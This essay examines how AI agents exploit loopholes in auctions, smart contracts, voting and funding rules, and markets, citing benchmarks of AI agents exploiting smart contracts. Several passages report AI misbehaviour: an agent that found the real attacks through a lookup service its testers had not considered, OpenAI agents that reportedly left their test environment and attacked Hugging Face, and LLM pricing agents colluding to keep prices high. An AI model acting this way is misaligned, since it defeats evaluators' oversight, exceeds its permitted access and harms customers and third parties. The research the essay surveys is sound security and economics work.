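Theorems about auctions and elections cover only the moves in their models. Real auctions and elections also depend on software, house rules and contract law, which can allow moves the designers didn't intend.

### An auction with one extra rule

Suppose a painting worth 100 euros to Maria is for sale in a second-price auction. Her only rival is an agent bidding for a gallery that wants to resell the painting. The resale price is equally likely to be 50 or 130, so the painting is worth 90 to the gallery on average. The agent bids 90, and Maria wins and pays 90.

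Now suppose the auction house lets any buyer return a painting within two weeks for a full refund. The house meant this for forgeries but didn't write that limit into its terms. The agent notices that it can buy the painting, find out the resale price, and return the painting if that price is only 50. It can now profit at any purchase price below 130, so it bids 130 and wins.

| | Maria's gain | Gallery's average gain | What the seller gets |
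|---|---|---|---|
| Sales are final | €10 | €0 | €90 |
| The agent uses the refund rule | €0 | €15 | €100 or the painting back, with equal probability |

The agent has followed the rules, and the winner still pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey's proof is still correct, but it assumes that a sale is final. Maria can't get the painting back by bidding better, since she would have to pay 130 for something worth 100 to her.

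### Exploits in tax law and finance

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2021) calls exploits like this hacks and argues that every system of rules allows them. Hockey players, for example, discovered that a curved stick made shots faster and the game more dangerous. The rules didn't forbid curved sticks because nobody had thought of them.

Tax law has more profitable examples. Technology companies moved profits to places with little or no tax by assigning their intellectual property to subsidiaries in Ireland and the Netherlands and exploiting how several countries' laws interacted. Schneier compares tax lawyers and accountants to hackers who read code line by line looking for flaws. He adds that not every mistake can be exploited. A typing error in a 2017 American tax law gave the families of dead soldiers unexpected bills of $10,000 or more, but nobody could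 use it to pay less.

Until recently, finding a new exploit took a person with expertise, time, creativity and luck. Schneier expected AI systems to search faster and consider options that people wouldn't, even if nobody told them to look for loopholes. In one simulation he describes, an AI system had to score against a goalkeeper. It learned to kick the ball out of bounds, because the goalkeeper then had to throw it back in and leave the goal empty.

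He predicted that financial systems would be among the first targets, because their rules are precise enough for a computer to work with. In 2021 he still called a world full of AI hackers a science-fiction problem. Less than five years later, AI agents were finding new flaws in financial software on their own.

### What agents found in smart contracts

A smart contract is a blockchain program that holds money and pays it out according to its code, without a person approving each payment. If the code allows a withdrawal, it goes through, whatever the programmer intended. Even a sound formula can go wrong in code, because a program has to round numbers that are exact on paper. In November 2025, an attacker exploited a rounding error to take over $120 million from Balancer, a currency-trading application.

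Xiao, Killian and colleagues describe that theft in a December 2025 study from the research programmes of Anthropic and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. They built SCONE-bench, a test based on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had an hour to find a flaw and write a program that made money from it, and each model got up to eight attempts per contract. To check that models weren't just remembering published attacks, the researchers separately examined attacks from after the models' training data ended. They also scanned 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws.

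| Test | Contracts | Exploited | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark, ten models together | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Attacks after the training cutoffs, best three models together | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Attacks after June 1, 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 20 | 13 | $3.7 million |
| Scan of recent contracts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |

The dollar values come from simulated thefts. The agents worked on isolated copies of the blockchains, each set to a moment before a real attack, and the researchers converted what the agents took to dollars at that day's exchange rate.

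The values aren't forecasts either, because the benchmark includes only contracts that people had already exploited and so leaves out the cost of searching through sound ones. Each agent also started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, far more than most attackers have, and didn't have to race against anyone. Two flaws account for 92% of the value in the post-cutoff group, so the share of its contracts that agents exploited is a more reliable measure of progress. That share rose from 2% to 56% in a year.

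The scan of recent contracts is closer to what an attacker would face. The two models found the same number of flaws, and GPT-5 was cheaper to run. Checking all 2,849 contracts with it cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so the profit would have been only $218. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money that the other flaw put at risk and returned it to its owners.

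### Finding a flaw and using it

Later tests give very different success rates. In February 2026, OpenAI and two crypto companies, Paradigm and OtterSec, released EVMbench, a set of 120 flaws that human auditors had reported in code-review contests. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, objected that the models might have seen many of these reports in training. They tested agents on 22 real attacks that happened after every model in their study was released.

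Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, tested newer models on a larger set of past attacks. When they asked agents to exploit a flaw, they told the agents its type and which function contained it.

*Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* reports a test in which researchers at the venture capital firm a16z crypto gave an ordinary coding agent 20 past incidents involving one type of flaw. The agent exploited ten. But it had used a service provided for looking up source code to find later transactions, including the real attacks, which the test's designers hadn't considered it might do. When the researchers blocked this, the agent succeeded only twice, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation went beyond their test environment and attacked the systems of another company,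 Hugging Face, as OpenAI later reported.

| Test | Best result at finding flaws | Best result at exploiting them |
|---|---|---|
| EVMbench | 45.6% | 72.2% of a selected subset |
| Peng and colleagues, 22 new attacks | 65% | 0% |
| a16z crypto, after closing the gap | 100% | 10% |
| Huang and colleagues | 37.5% | 43.7% of the original attackers' profit, on average |

EVMbench concluded that finding a flaw was harder than exploiting it. Peng and colleagues found the opposite on new attacks, and the a16z agent also identified flaws that it couldn't turn into a profit. SCONE-bench's success rates may be higher partly because its agents were given more at the start, including the source code, account balances and ample funds. Peng's agents had to retrieve the blockchain's data and prepare the funds themselves.

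These results don't show that exploitation will stay difficult. Peng and colleagues ran their tests in early March 2026, and newer models may do better. Some of the team also work with BlockSec, a security company that has an interest in human experts still being needed. In the a16z study, the agent's success rate rose from 10% to 70% when the researchers gave it written procedures for this type of attack. The improvement is probably overstated because the procedures were based on the same 20 incidents used in the test, but it suggests that a skilled person could supply much of what the agent lacked.

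### Who can afford to search

An attacker doesn't need a reliable agent if each attempt costs a dollar or two and a rare success pays thousands. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, estimate the expected profit from analysing one contract as

ρ × *P* × *S* × *R* − *C*.

Here ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, *P* is the chance of finishing before someone else uses the flaw, and *S* is the agent's success rate. *R* is the revenue from an exploit, and *C* is the cost of the analysis.

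One estimate is that if one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, attackers start to profit when an exploit is worth $6,000, while defenders need $60,000. Such a gap could arise if, for example, checking a contract costs $6 and the agent never misses a flaw, so finding one costs $6,000 on average. An attacker who keeps the flaw's full value would then break even at $6,000, but a defender who reports it for a 10% bounty would need it to be worth $60,000.

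The same 10% bounty would have made the scan by Xiao and colleagues a bad investment for a defender. The scan cost $1,738 for each flaw GPT-5 found. The average flaw was worth $1,847 to an attacker, so the bounty would have paid about $185. Even that payment was unlikely, since one developer didn't reply to the researchers and they found no way to contact the other.

These figures describe outsiders who search other people's contracts. Developers are in a better position because they only have to check their own code, and they have reason to check it thoroughly because a flaw could lose all the money it holds. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw each time it runs, independently of earlier runs. At $1.22 a run, a developer could run it 100 times for $122 and have a 99.4% chance of finding the flaw. An attacker doesn't know which contracts have flaws and has to pay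 for many searches that find nothing.

But developers have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Crypto Valley Journal's *OpenZeppelin co-founder calls all of DeFi unsafe* reports that Manuel Aráoz, co-founder of the security firm OpenZeppelin, gave this as a reason to withdraw from smart-contract finance altogether. If a contract has 20 flaws and a developer has a 95% chance of finding each, the developer has only a 36% chance of finding them all.

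A difference in capability makes this worse. If the attacker's agent understands a type of flaw that the developer's agent can't recognise, the developer could run that agent a thousand times and still miss the flaw. Schneier's argument that AI will eventually favour defenders therefore depends on defenders having agents about as good as the attackers'.

### What defenders can do

Developers can use agents to scan a contract for flaws before release, when nobody can steal from it yet. Existing agents would catch some flaws. Nearly every agent that Peng and colleagues tested found the flaws behind six of their 22 attacks. But the best agent in their wider tests found only 47.5% of the flaws in EVMbench, so a clean scan can give developers false confidence.

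Designers who find a flaw after release may be unable to fix it, because many contracts can't be changed. Of the 541 attacks that Huang and colleagues collected, 388 involved contracts with no mechanism for replacing their code. Even when a repair is possible, it has to stop the attack without breaking the contract for honest users. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, the agent that was best at exploiting flaws, blocked the original attack in 48% of cases but kept legitimate transactions working in only half of those. Another agent blocked 99% of attacks, but nearly all of its repairs also blocked honest users.

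Contracts that can change are easier to repair, but somebody must have the power to change them. This conflicts with Buterin's advice to change a neutral mechanism rarely, since whoever can fix a flaw may also be able to favour friends.

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than scanning. It mathematically proves that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, including those nobody has tried, so even a better search can't find an exception if the proof is correct. But the specification may leave something out. Even if a programmer proved that the software in Maria's auction always charges the second-highest bid, the gallery could still exploit the refund rule.

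A system can also fail in the parts its proof doesn't cover. OpenZeppelin's analysis of a $292 million loss at KelpDAO, cited by Crypto Valley Journal, found no bug in the audited contract. The problem was how its operators had set up the connection to another blockchain.

Designers can also check individual transactions. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) proposes doing this for AI agents with guards that use an automated solver. Its evaluation uses 260 simulated scenarios and counts a scenario as harmful if, without any defence, more than $1 would reach an attacker or be destroyed, or a vault would change owner. This definition covers the most obvious losses, but anyone using such a guard still has to decide in advance what counts as harm.

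A program that never changes has a limited number of flaws, and each one that developers fix is gone for good. For this reason, Schneier expects defenders to win in the long run, after a dangerous period when attackers search old code that nobody can repair. But developers keep adding new code, which brings new flaws. They released 9.4 million contracts on Binance Smart Chain alone between April and October 2025. Most never held much money, but new code can interact with old code in ways that neither developer expected.

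Caps and delays can help even when nobody knows where the flaw is. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount attackers took from a contract had almost no relationship to its complexity and seemed to depend mainly on how much money it held. A cap on deposits or withdrawals therefore limits the loss from any flaw and may make searching for flaws unprofitable. But designers may have to lower the cap over time, since the number of tokens (units of text a model processes) needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models.

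A delay before large withdrawals gives defenders time to notice an attack, but this helps only if someone can stop the payment. Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, goes further and says that the human process smart contracts remove is a security feature. However, delays make honest users wait, and a person who can stop a theft could also stop a legitimate payment.

Defenders have to act quickly as well. Gervais and Zhou estimate that their best model had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the real attack if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, and a 21% chance if it started a week later. These estimates use the 19 attacks for which they could date the flaw, and about half of those flaws had existed for more than 24 days. If attackers also have fast agents, defenders may have much less time.

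### Laws and markets

Nobody can write a complete specification for a tax system, because what a law means depends on other laws, court decisions, and sometimes the laws of other countries. The Irish and Dutch subsidiaries exploited several tax systems at once, so a legislature that had checked only its own laws could have missed the problem.

This ambiguity can also protect the law. When a 2017 reform limited American tax deductions for local property taxes, some taxpayers tried to pay their 2018 bills before the limit took effect. Just before the end of the year, the tax authority ruled that most of these early payments wouldn't avoid the limit. A judge could similarly decide that the auction house's refund rule covered only forgeries. A smart contract runs automatically, so the exploit is complete before anyone can consider the rule's purpose.

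Schneier expected ambiguous language to hold AI systems back for a while. That protection is probably weaker now that language models can work with long legal texts, but feedback on legal loopholes is still slow. An agent can try an exploit on a copy of a blockchain and see immediately whether it made money, but it may take years to learn whether a court will accept a new tax scheme. Schneier also warns that flexible rules leave more room for interpretation, and therefore more loopholes for people to exploit.

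Legislators can still scan a bill for loopholes before they pass it. Schneier suggests that a journalist or watchdog could use AI to do this, so the public could debate the loopholes before anyone profited from them. But legislators might leave a loophole in place, and lobbyists create some on purpose. If agents found hundreds of loopholes in existing law at once, no legislature could close them fast enough. Caps and delays would help more, because they don't require anyone to find the loophole first. For example, a government could limit the total relief one taxpayer can claim, or review unusually large refunds before paying them.

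Markets are even harder to specify, because participants can invent new products and trade in several places at once. A proof about one exchange doesn't cover what its traders stand to gain on another. But prices give fast feedback, unlike courts, which is partly why Schneier expected AI systems to find new exploits in finance early. He thought some might be too complicated for people to notice. He also expected most of the gains to go to those who already have wealth and power, because they would direct the search.

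## What if one actor can be many participants, or many can act as one?

An agent can gain an advantage by making the same ordinary move under a hundred names, even if it can't find a move the rules didn't anticipate. Neutral rules treat all participants alike, so their effects depend heavily on who counts as a participant. AI agents make it easier to create extra participants, and may also make it easier for separate participants to act together.

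### Telling one actor from many

Douceur (2002) concluded in *The Sybil Attack* that computers on an open network can practically never work out how many separate parties they are dealing with unless a trusted authority vouches for identities.

A computer on such a network sees only messages. The only direct way for two identities to prove that they belong to different parties is to do something that a single party couldn't. For example, the network might send each identity a different numerical puzzle that takes an ordinary computer the full ten minutes allowed. A hundred answers would then require the
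 work of a hundred ordinary computers, but one party with a hundred times as much computing power could supply them all. Douceur proves that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can always present ρ identities. Harder puzzles would reduce the number of fakes, but they would also shut out people with ordinary computers.

The network also has to test everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers one at a time, the same computer can solve one puzzle after another and collect an identity for each. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker with the resources of eleven ordinary participants can create ten false members, which can then vouch for any number of others.

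Douceur lists the conditions under which a network could do without an authority, and the first is that all participants have "nearly identical resource constraints". Most theorems about mechanisms assume a fixed list of players, so they don't include this condition. Douceur considered the condition unrealistic for any large system. When it fails, a rule that gives each identity one vote in effect gives the most votes to whoever has the most resources.

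### What a hundred names are worth

Quadratic funding, which Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed, shows how much extra names can be worth. It is a way to share public money among projects according to how many people support them. A fund tops up private donations until each project has

total funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²,

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the donations from each identity. If one person gives €100, the total is (√100)² = €100, so the fund adds nothing. If 100 people give €1 each, the total is (100 × √1)² = €10,000, and the fund adds €9,900.

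Now suppose Bob splits his €100 among 100 accounts and gives it all to a project he secretly owns. The formula again produces €10,000, so he gets his €100 back with a profit of €9,900. In general, a gift of *g* split equally among *n* names brings in *n* × *g*. If the fund has a fixed budget and divides it in proportion to these claims, Bob takes the money from other projects. A genuine project with 100 real donors of €1 each would have to split the budget equally with him.

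The subsidy comes entirely from pairs of donors. Bob's 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs, and the formula pays €2 for each. *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, suggests paying less for a pair when there is weaker evidence that either account belongs to a unique person. That would limit the damage, but somebody would still have to check identities.

Buterin argues in his 2019 essay "On Collusion" (reprinted in *Proof of Stake*) that no formula can avoid this. Suppose an author's blog posts benefit 10,000 readers a little each. Each reader will leave it to the others to support the author unless sending him $1 costs that reader much less than $1. But then an attacker with 10,000 accounts can send himself $1 from each at the same low cost. A rule that ignores identity can't subsidize the readers without also subsidizing the attacker.

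### Why rewards follow resources

Proof of work avoids this problem because it pays for computing power, however many names a miner uses. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked which other rules could do the same. They looked for a way to divide each block's reward that meets the following conditions:

- Rewards depend on how much computing power each miner contributes, not on the miner's name.
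- The rule pays out the whole reward and never charges a miner.
- No miner gains by splitting their computing power among several names.
- No group of miners can all gain by merging under one name and sharing the proceeds in proportion to their computing power.

Chen and colleagues proved that if miners care only about their average reward, the proportional rule is the only one that works. Suppose, for example, that a network has ten identical machines, four in a warehouse and six belonging to hobbyists with one each. If every machine had its own name, each would have to get 10% of the reward. If the rule paid the warehouse less than 40% under a single name, its owner could use four names and get 40%. If it paid more than 40%, four owners of single machines could merge and all do better. The rule therefore has to pay the warehouse exactly 40%. They extend the same reasoning to networks with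 any number of large miners.

| Reward in proportion to | Warehouse under one name | Warehouse under four names | Each hobbyist if the warehouse uses one name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Its square | 73% | 40% | 4.5% |
| Its square root | 25% | 40% | 12.5% |

The warehouse's owner could undo the square-root rule's benefit to small miners by registering each machine separately. Rewarding the square of computing power would stop miners from splitting, but it would encourage them to merge and make the inequality worse. A designer who doesn't know who owns which machine therefore can't give small miners more than their proportional share if large miners can split freely. Under any rule that met these conditions, the warehouse with 10,000 machines would earn 10,000 times as much as its single-machine rival.

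Chen and colleagues also considered rules that withhold part of the reward. Under a slightly stronger condition against merging, such a rule must still divide the rest in proportion to computing power.

The result changes if miners dislike risk and each block's whole reward goes to a single winner, as in Bitcoin. Two miners with equal computing power can then merge, double their chance of winning and split the prize. Their average income stays the same but becomes steadier, so both prefer to merge. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can meet all the conditions unless it pays nothing. Most Bitcoin miners join pools, and the largest pool controlled about 20% of the network's computing power in 2019. Dividing each block's reward among all the miners who worked on it would remove this reason for merging.

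Buterin sees a similar advantage in letting people vote with their coins, since splitting coins among accounts doesn't create more votes. But people with more coins then get more votes.

### Elections with false names

Most elections are supposed to count people equally, so votes can't simply follow resources. A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting extra votes. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out every such rule that also treats all candidates alike and never makes a voter wish they had stayed at home. They all work like this:

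1. With some fixed probability, which may be zero, the rule picks a candidate at random.
2. Otherwise, it draws two candidates at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that candidate wins.
3. If even one voter disagrees, the rule tosses a coin between the two.

In a two-candidate election where 999 of 1,000 voters prefer A, B would still win half the time under the rule. The rule can't respond to the size of a majority, because a voter with enough accounts could manufacture one. It can respond to unanimity, because extra accounts can't remove someone else's objection. The rule that drew two candidates at random and held a majority vote between them made honesty a dominant strategy, but a voter with enough accounts could win every such vote.

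Majorities can matter again if extra votes cost something. The rule then only has to ensure that an extra vote never helps a voter by more than it costs. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) shows that with two candidates, the best rule of this kind almost always elects the majority's choice when the electorate is large enough. But if groups can share the cost of extra votes, the best rule that resists such groups elects the majority's choice much less reliably. AI agents could also weaken this protection by making convincing false voters cheaper to create.

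### When separate bidders act as one

In a second-price auction for a single item, a bidder can't gain by using false names, because an extra bid either has no effect or raises the price that bidder pays. But several bidders can gain by acting as one.

Suppose two dealers value a painting at €100 and €90, and Maria values it at €60. If all three bid honestly, the first dealer wins and pays €90. If the second dealer agrees to stay away, the first pays only €60, and they can share the €30 they save.

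| | Price | Dealers' joint gain | Maria's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bid honestly | €90 | €10 | €0 |
| The second dealer stays away | €60 | €40 | €0 |

The seller bears the whole loss. The highest bid against Maria is €100 in both cases, so bidding her true value is still her best strategy and the collusion doesn't hurt her. Even if she valued the painting at €110, she would win and pay €100 whether or not the dealers colluded.

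The second dealer can't profit by breaking the agreement either. His partner still bids €100, so he would have to pay €100 for a painting worth €90 to him. In a first-price auction, the first dealer would want to bid only slightly more than Maria, perhaps €61, and the second could profit by breaking the agreement and bidding €62. The format that protects Maria from cleverer bidders therefore also makes it easier for dealers to collude against the seller.

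Buterin argues that collusion causes trouble for mechanisms in general. Suppose three people divide a prize by majority vote, starting with a third each. Two of them can agree to take half each and leave the third with nothing. The person left out can then offer one of them two thirds to switch sides. This can continue indefinitely, because some majority can always do better. Coalitions of separate people are therefore fragile, but if one actor controls 51 of 100 accounts, nobody can break up that majority by offering some of the accounts a better deal.

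An attacker can also pay real people instead of inventing fake ones. In the blog example, he could pay 10,000 readers one cent each to support him instead of the author. He would spend $100 and receive $10,000. Such bribes may be hard to recognize. Buterin imagines, for example, a currency exchange that charges no fees, offers an unusually good service, and uses its customers' coins to vote.

Some mechanisms resist both bribes and false names by making people bet on their votes. For example, users might put down a deposit when they recommend a post and lose it if a panel of moderators later rejects the post. A one-cent bribe would then be too small to buy a recommendation that could cost the user several dollars. But this requires a trusted panel or a market price to settle the bets, and Buterin doesn't think it can solve the general problem of funding public goods.

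### High prices without an agreement

The two dealers had to agree on who would stay away, but sellers' pricing programs may be able to keep prices high without communicating at all. Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that bring the most reward. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one undercut the other, the other punished it, and prices later rose again.

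Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Lee cites later studies in which high prices came from programs that hadn't explored enough alternatives. In another, the outcome depended on whether programs learned from the profits they would have made at other prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learning programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them.

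Language models avoid much of that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market and told them to maximize long-run profit. According to Lee, prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the agents' written plans mentioned a fear of price wars. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how high prices rose.

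Some evidence also comes from real markets, though most of it concerns simpler software. Lee cites research on German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. In other research, prices rose for all sellers when some could change their prices faster than others.

These experiments mostly used identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents differ, mainly using DeepSeek-R1. They made some agents "patient" by telling them to maximize profit over a long period, and gave some agents less information about their competitors' past prices.

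| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly affected the final price. The larger model led in setting a high price, and the smaller one followed. Customers therefore can't count on differences in ability between sellers' agents to bring prices down.

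Leading doesn't necessarily pay, however. Lee put four sellers in a market where the competitive price was 1.33 and the price that maximized their joint profit was 2.05. When all four used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from colluding, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. When all four used GPT, they captured none, because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

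When Lee mixed the models, Gemini tended to raise prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. This makes it harder to decide who should be liable, since the seller that raised the price may not be the one that profited most. Existing competition law also generally requires an agreement, which these agents never made. All four models were the cheapest their companies offered and used little or no reasoning, so Lee's results may reflect the models' habits more than differences in ability.

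The findings conflict on how easily collusion breaks down. Keppo and colleagues saw it weaken with four sellers, while Lee's four Claude sellers captured most of the possible profit. Mixing models from different companies didn't reliably reduce collusion in Lee's experiment, and Lee reports that *Institutional AI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for pairs of sellers. *Institutional AI* also found that telling agents not to collude didn't help, although an outside enforcement system did. But Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions did affect the agents they tested.

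A platform and its sellers might also collude in this way. *Institutional AI* describes research in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' AI agents. Each customer had an agent, but the agent's biases still left the customer worse off.

### Counting people again

If identity is the problem, one answer is the trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes digital credentials that let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential. A website where the person used it would see a pseudonym that neither the issuer nor any other site could connect to the person's activity elsewhere.

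The proposal relies on AI systems not yet being able to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. An issuer might therefore require people to appear in person or show a physical document. The credential wouldn't prevent people from using AI agents, but a website could use it to limit how many accounts each person had. Bob's 100 donations would count as one, and quadratic funding would again add nothing to his €100.

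Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organization has too much power over who can take part. But a person might then be able to get one credential from each. With five credentials, Bob could turn his €100 into €500. A mechanism that needs an exact count would have to accept only one issuer or detect duplicates, and either would give someone more control. Credentials can also exclude people who struggle to get them, and Buterin warns that criminals or hostile governments could produce false passports in large numbers if it were profitable enough.

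Adler and colleagues point to early schemes, including a Person Credential in British Columbia and the European Union's plans for digital wallets that protect privacy. The blockchain project Idena went further and tried to build a whole system on one identity per person. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows it from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena verified that its participants were human and counted them correctly, but hidden groups quickly formed. Most were run by "puppeteers", who could each control many participants and at best paid them to keep proving that they were unique.

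Buterin proposes making identities impossible to sell credibly. Suppose Ines sells Bob the secret key that controls her vote. If she can secretly replace it, Bob can't tell whether the key he bought still works, so he has little reason to pay for it. This wouldn't help if Bob's company had created the account for her and kept the key from the start, so Buterin thinks people may have to collect their first key in person.

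Secret voting also doesn't prevent someone from bribing the whole electorate. *MACI and group bribe attacks* describes how this could work in MACI, a voting system designed to stop bribes to individuals. The briber promises to pay every registered voter if a proposal passes, so he doesn't need to know how anyone voted. If the proposal would cost Ines €3 and the bribe is €5, she now wants it to pass, and a strategy-proof rule will record that preference.

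A credential also can't prevent persuasion. If an AI system talks 1,000 people into supporting a proposal, they are still 1,000 real people with one vote each. And if Maria and the gallery's owner have one credential each, the owner can still send an agent that understands the market far better than Maria's does. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials could help expose agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve, but this wouldn't make Maria's agent any better at serving her goals.

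## How do identical rules turn small advantages into large shares?

Even when everyone is limited to one identity, some participants are more capable than others, and under many neutral rules a modest advantage is enough to win a large share. This can happen in a single round, because someone who can compete with fewer resources has reason to compete more. It can also build up over many rounds if people use what they win in one round to compete harder in the next.

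### A lottery with one cheaper ticket

Suppose ten people compete for a €1,000 prize by buying lottery tickets. The organiser draws one ticket, so each person's chance of winning equals their share of the tickets. Bitcoin mining works much like this, with computing power in place of tickets. Proportional rewards like these are hard to avoid when participants can use false names.

An extra ticket is worth less to someone who already holds many, because it partly competes with their own. If there are *Q* tickets in total and a person holds a share *x* of them, one more ticket adds about €1,000 × (1 − *x*)/*Q* to their expected winnings. They should keep buying until this equals *c*, the cost of a ticket to them, which gives *x* = 1 − *cQ*/1,000. The shares of all *n* participants must add up to 1. This determines *Q*, and substituting it back gives participant *i*'s share in equilibrium:

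share of *i* = 1 − (*n* − 1)*c*ᵢ/Σ*c*ⱼ,

where Σ*c*ⱼ is the sum of everyone's ticket costs. If tickets cost all ten people €1, each ends up with 10%. Now suppose that one of them can get tickets more cheaply:

| Cost of a ticket to the cheap participant | Their share | Their expected profit | Each rival's share | Each rival's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1.00 | 10% | €10 | 10% | €10 |
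| €0.80 | 27% | €70 | 8% | €7 |
| €0.50 | 53% | €277 | 5% | €3 |

A 20% discount raises one participant's share from 10% to 27% and makes their profit seven times as large. Profit rises faster than the share because it equals the prize times the square of the share. Every ticket still has the same chance of winning, whoever holds it. The rivals buy fewer tickets because the discounted participant's purchases have made each ticket less likely to win.

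Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, use this model to explain why a few miners came to dominate Bitcoin. They prove that if one miner's costs are 20% lower than another's and both take part, the cheaper miner must have at least 20% of all the computing power, however many others join. A miner does best to stay out altogether if the percentages by which its cheaper rivals undercut it add up to 100% or more. For example, three rivals with costs 20% lower and five with costs 10% lower would keep a miner out, because the total is 110%.

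Electricity prices vary greatly from place to place, so cost gaps of this size are realistic. When Arnosti and Weinberg wrote their paper, four mining pools produced more than half of Bitcoin's blocks. A pool combines many people's machines, but the paper also cites an estimate that eleven large organisations controlled over half of the world's mining power.

Concentration is greater still if large participants get more for each euro they spend. Arnosti and Weinberg model this by making rewards proportional to computing power raised to a power α. If α is 1.1, a miner who doubles its computing power multiplies its weight in the lottery by 2.14 instead of 2. At most eleven miners can then take part, even if their costs are identical. Established miners may also keep out a more efficient newcomer. In the extreme case of α = 2, two miners can each hold half of the market while a third, whose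 costs are 29% lower, does best to stay out.

In the model, the prize is fixed and everyone knows everyone else's costs. Participants decide only once how much to invest, which is why the lower-cost participant's share stops at 27%. If participants can reinvest their winnings, a small advantage may keep growing.

### When a small edge compounds

Suppose Maria and an AI agent start with €100 each and bet against each other on a long series of events, each of which has a 60% chance of happening. The agent knows this, but Maria thinks the chance is 50%. For each event, they trade a contract that pays €1 if it happens, with no fees, at the price where the agent wants to buy exactly as many contracts as Maria wants to sell. Both decide how much to bet using the Kelly criterion, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run.

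The first contract trades at €0.55. The agent stakes €11.11 on the event, and Maria stakes €9.09 against it. Whoever is right wins the other's stake. The agent gains about €1 on average.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show what happens when such bets continue. Each result multiplies a bettor's wealth by the probability that the bettor gave it, divided by the probability that the price gave it. The price is the same for both sides, so it cancels out when we compare them. If the event happens, the agent's wealth relative to Maria's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If it doesn't, the multiplier is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The logarithm of this ratio therefore grows on average by

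0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per bet.

If the event happens 60% of the time, as it typically will over a long series, Maria's wealth shrinks like this:

| Bets so far | Maria's share of the money | Price of the next contract | Chance that Maria is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | €0.55 | None (both have €100) |
| 100 | 12% | €0.59 | 18% |
| 500 | Under 0.01% | €0.60 | 1% |

Maria still wins 40% of the bets, so she could easily mistake her losses for bad luck. The more often she bets, the sooner those losses ruin her. At one bet a week, 500 bets would take almost ten years, but two trading programs could make that many in a day.

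As the agent gets richer, the price also becomes more accurate. The price is an average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it moves towards the belief of whoever has been winning. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 bettors never changed their minds about how likely an event was. Yet the price closely followed how often the event had occurred, because money kept moving to the bettors whose beliefs fitted the results. Anyone who uses the price to plan can benefit from this concentration, even without betting.

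Maria is certain to keep her €100 if she stays out of the market. She could also protect herself by betting less. Staking half of what the Kelly criterion recommends is equivalent to betting as if the true chance lay halfway between her own estimate and the market price. The less she trusts her judgement relative to the market's, the less she should stake.

### When the better forecaster doesn't win

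Economists call the idea that markets move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs the market selection hypothesis. Alvaro Sandroni proved a version of it in 2000, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended it to a much wider class of economies. If some traders have correct beliefs, those with persistently wrong ones end up with almost nothing, provided that:

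- markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on every possible outcome;
- all traders are equally patient;
- the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

Under these conditions, how much risk traders like to take doesn't affect which of them comes to dominate the market. If nobody has correct beliefs, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth dominates, and prices stay slightly wrong.

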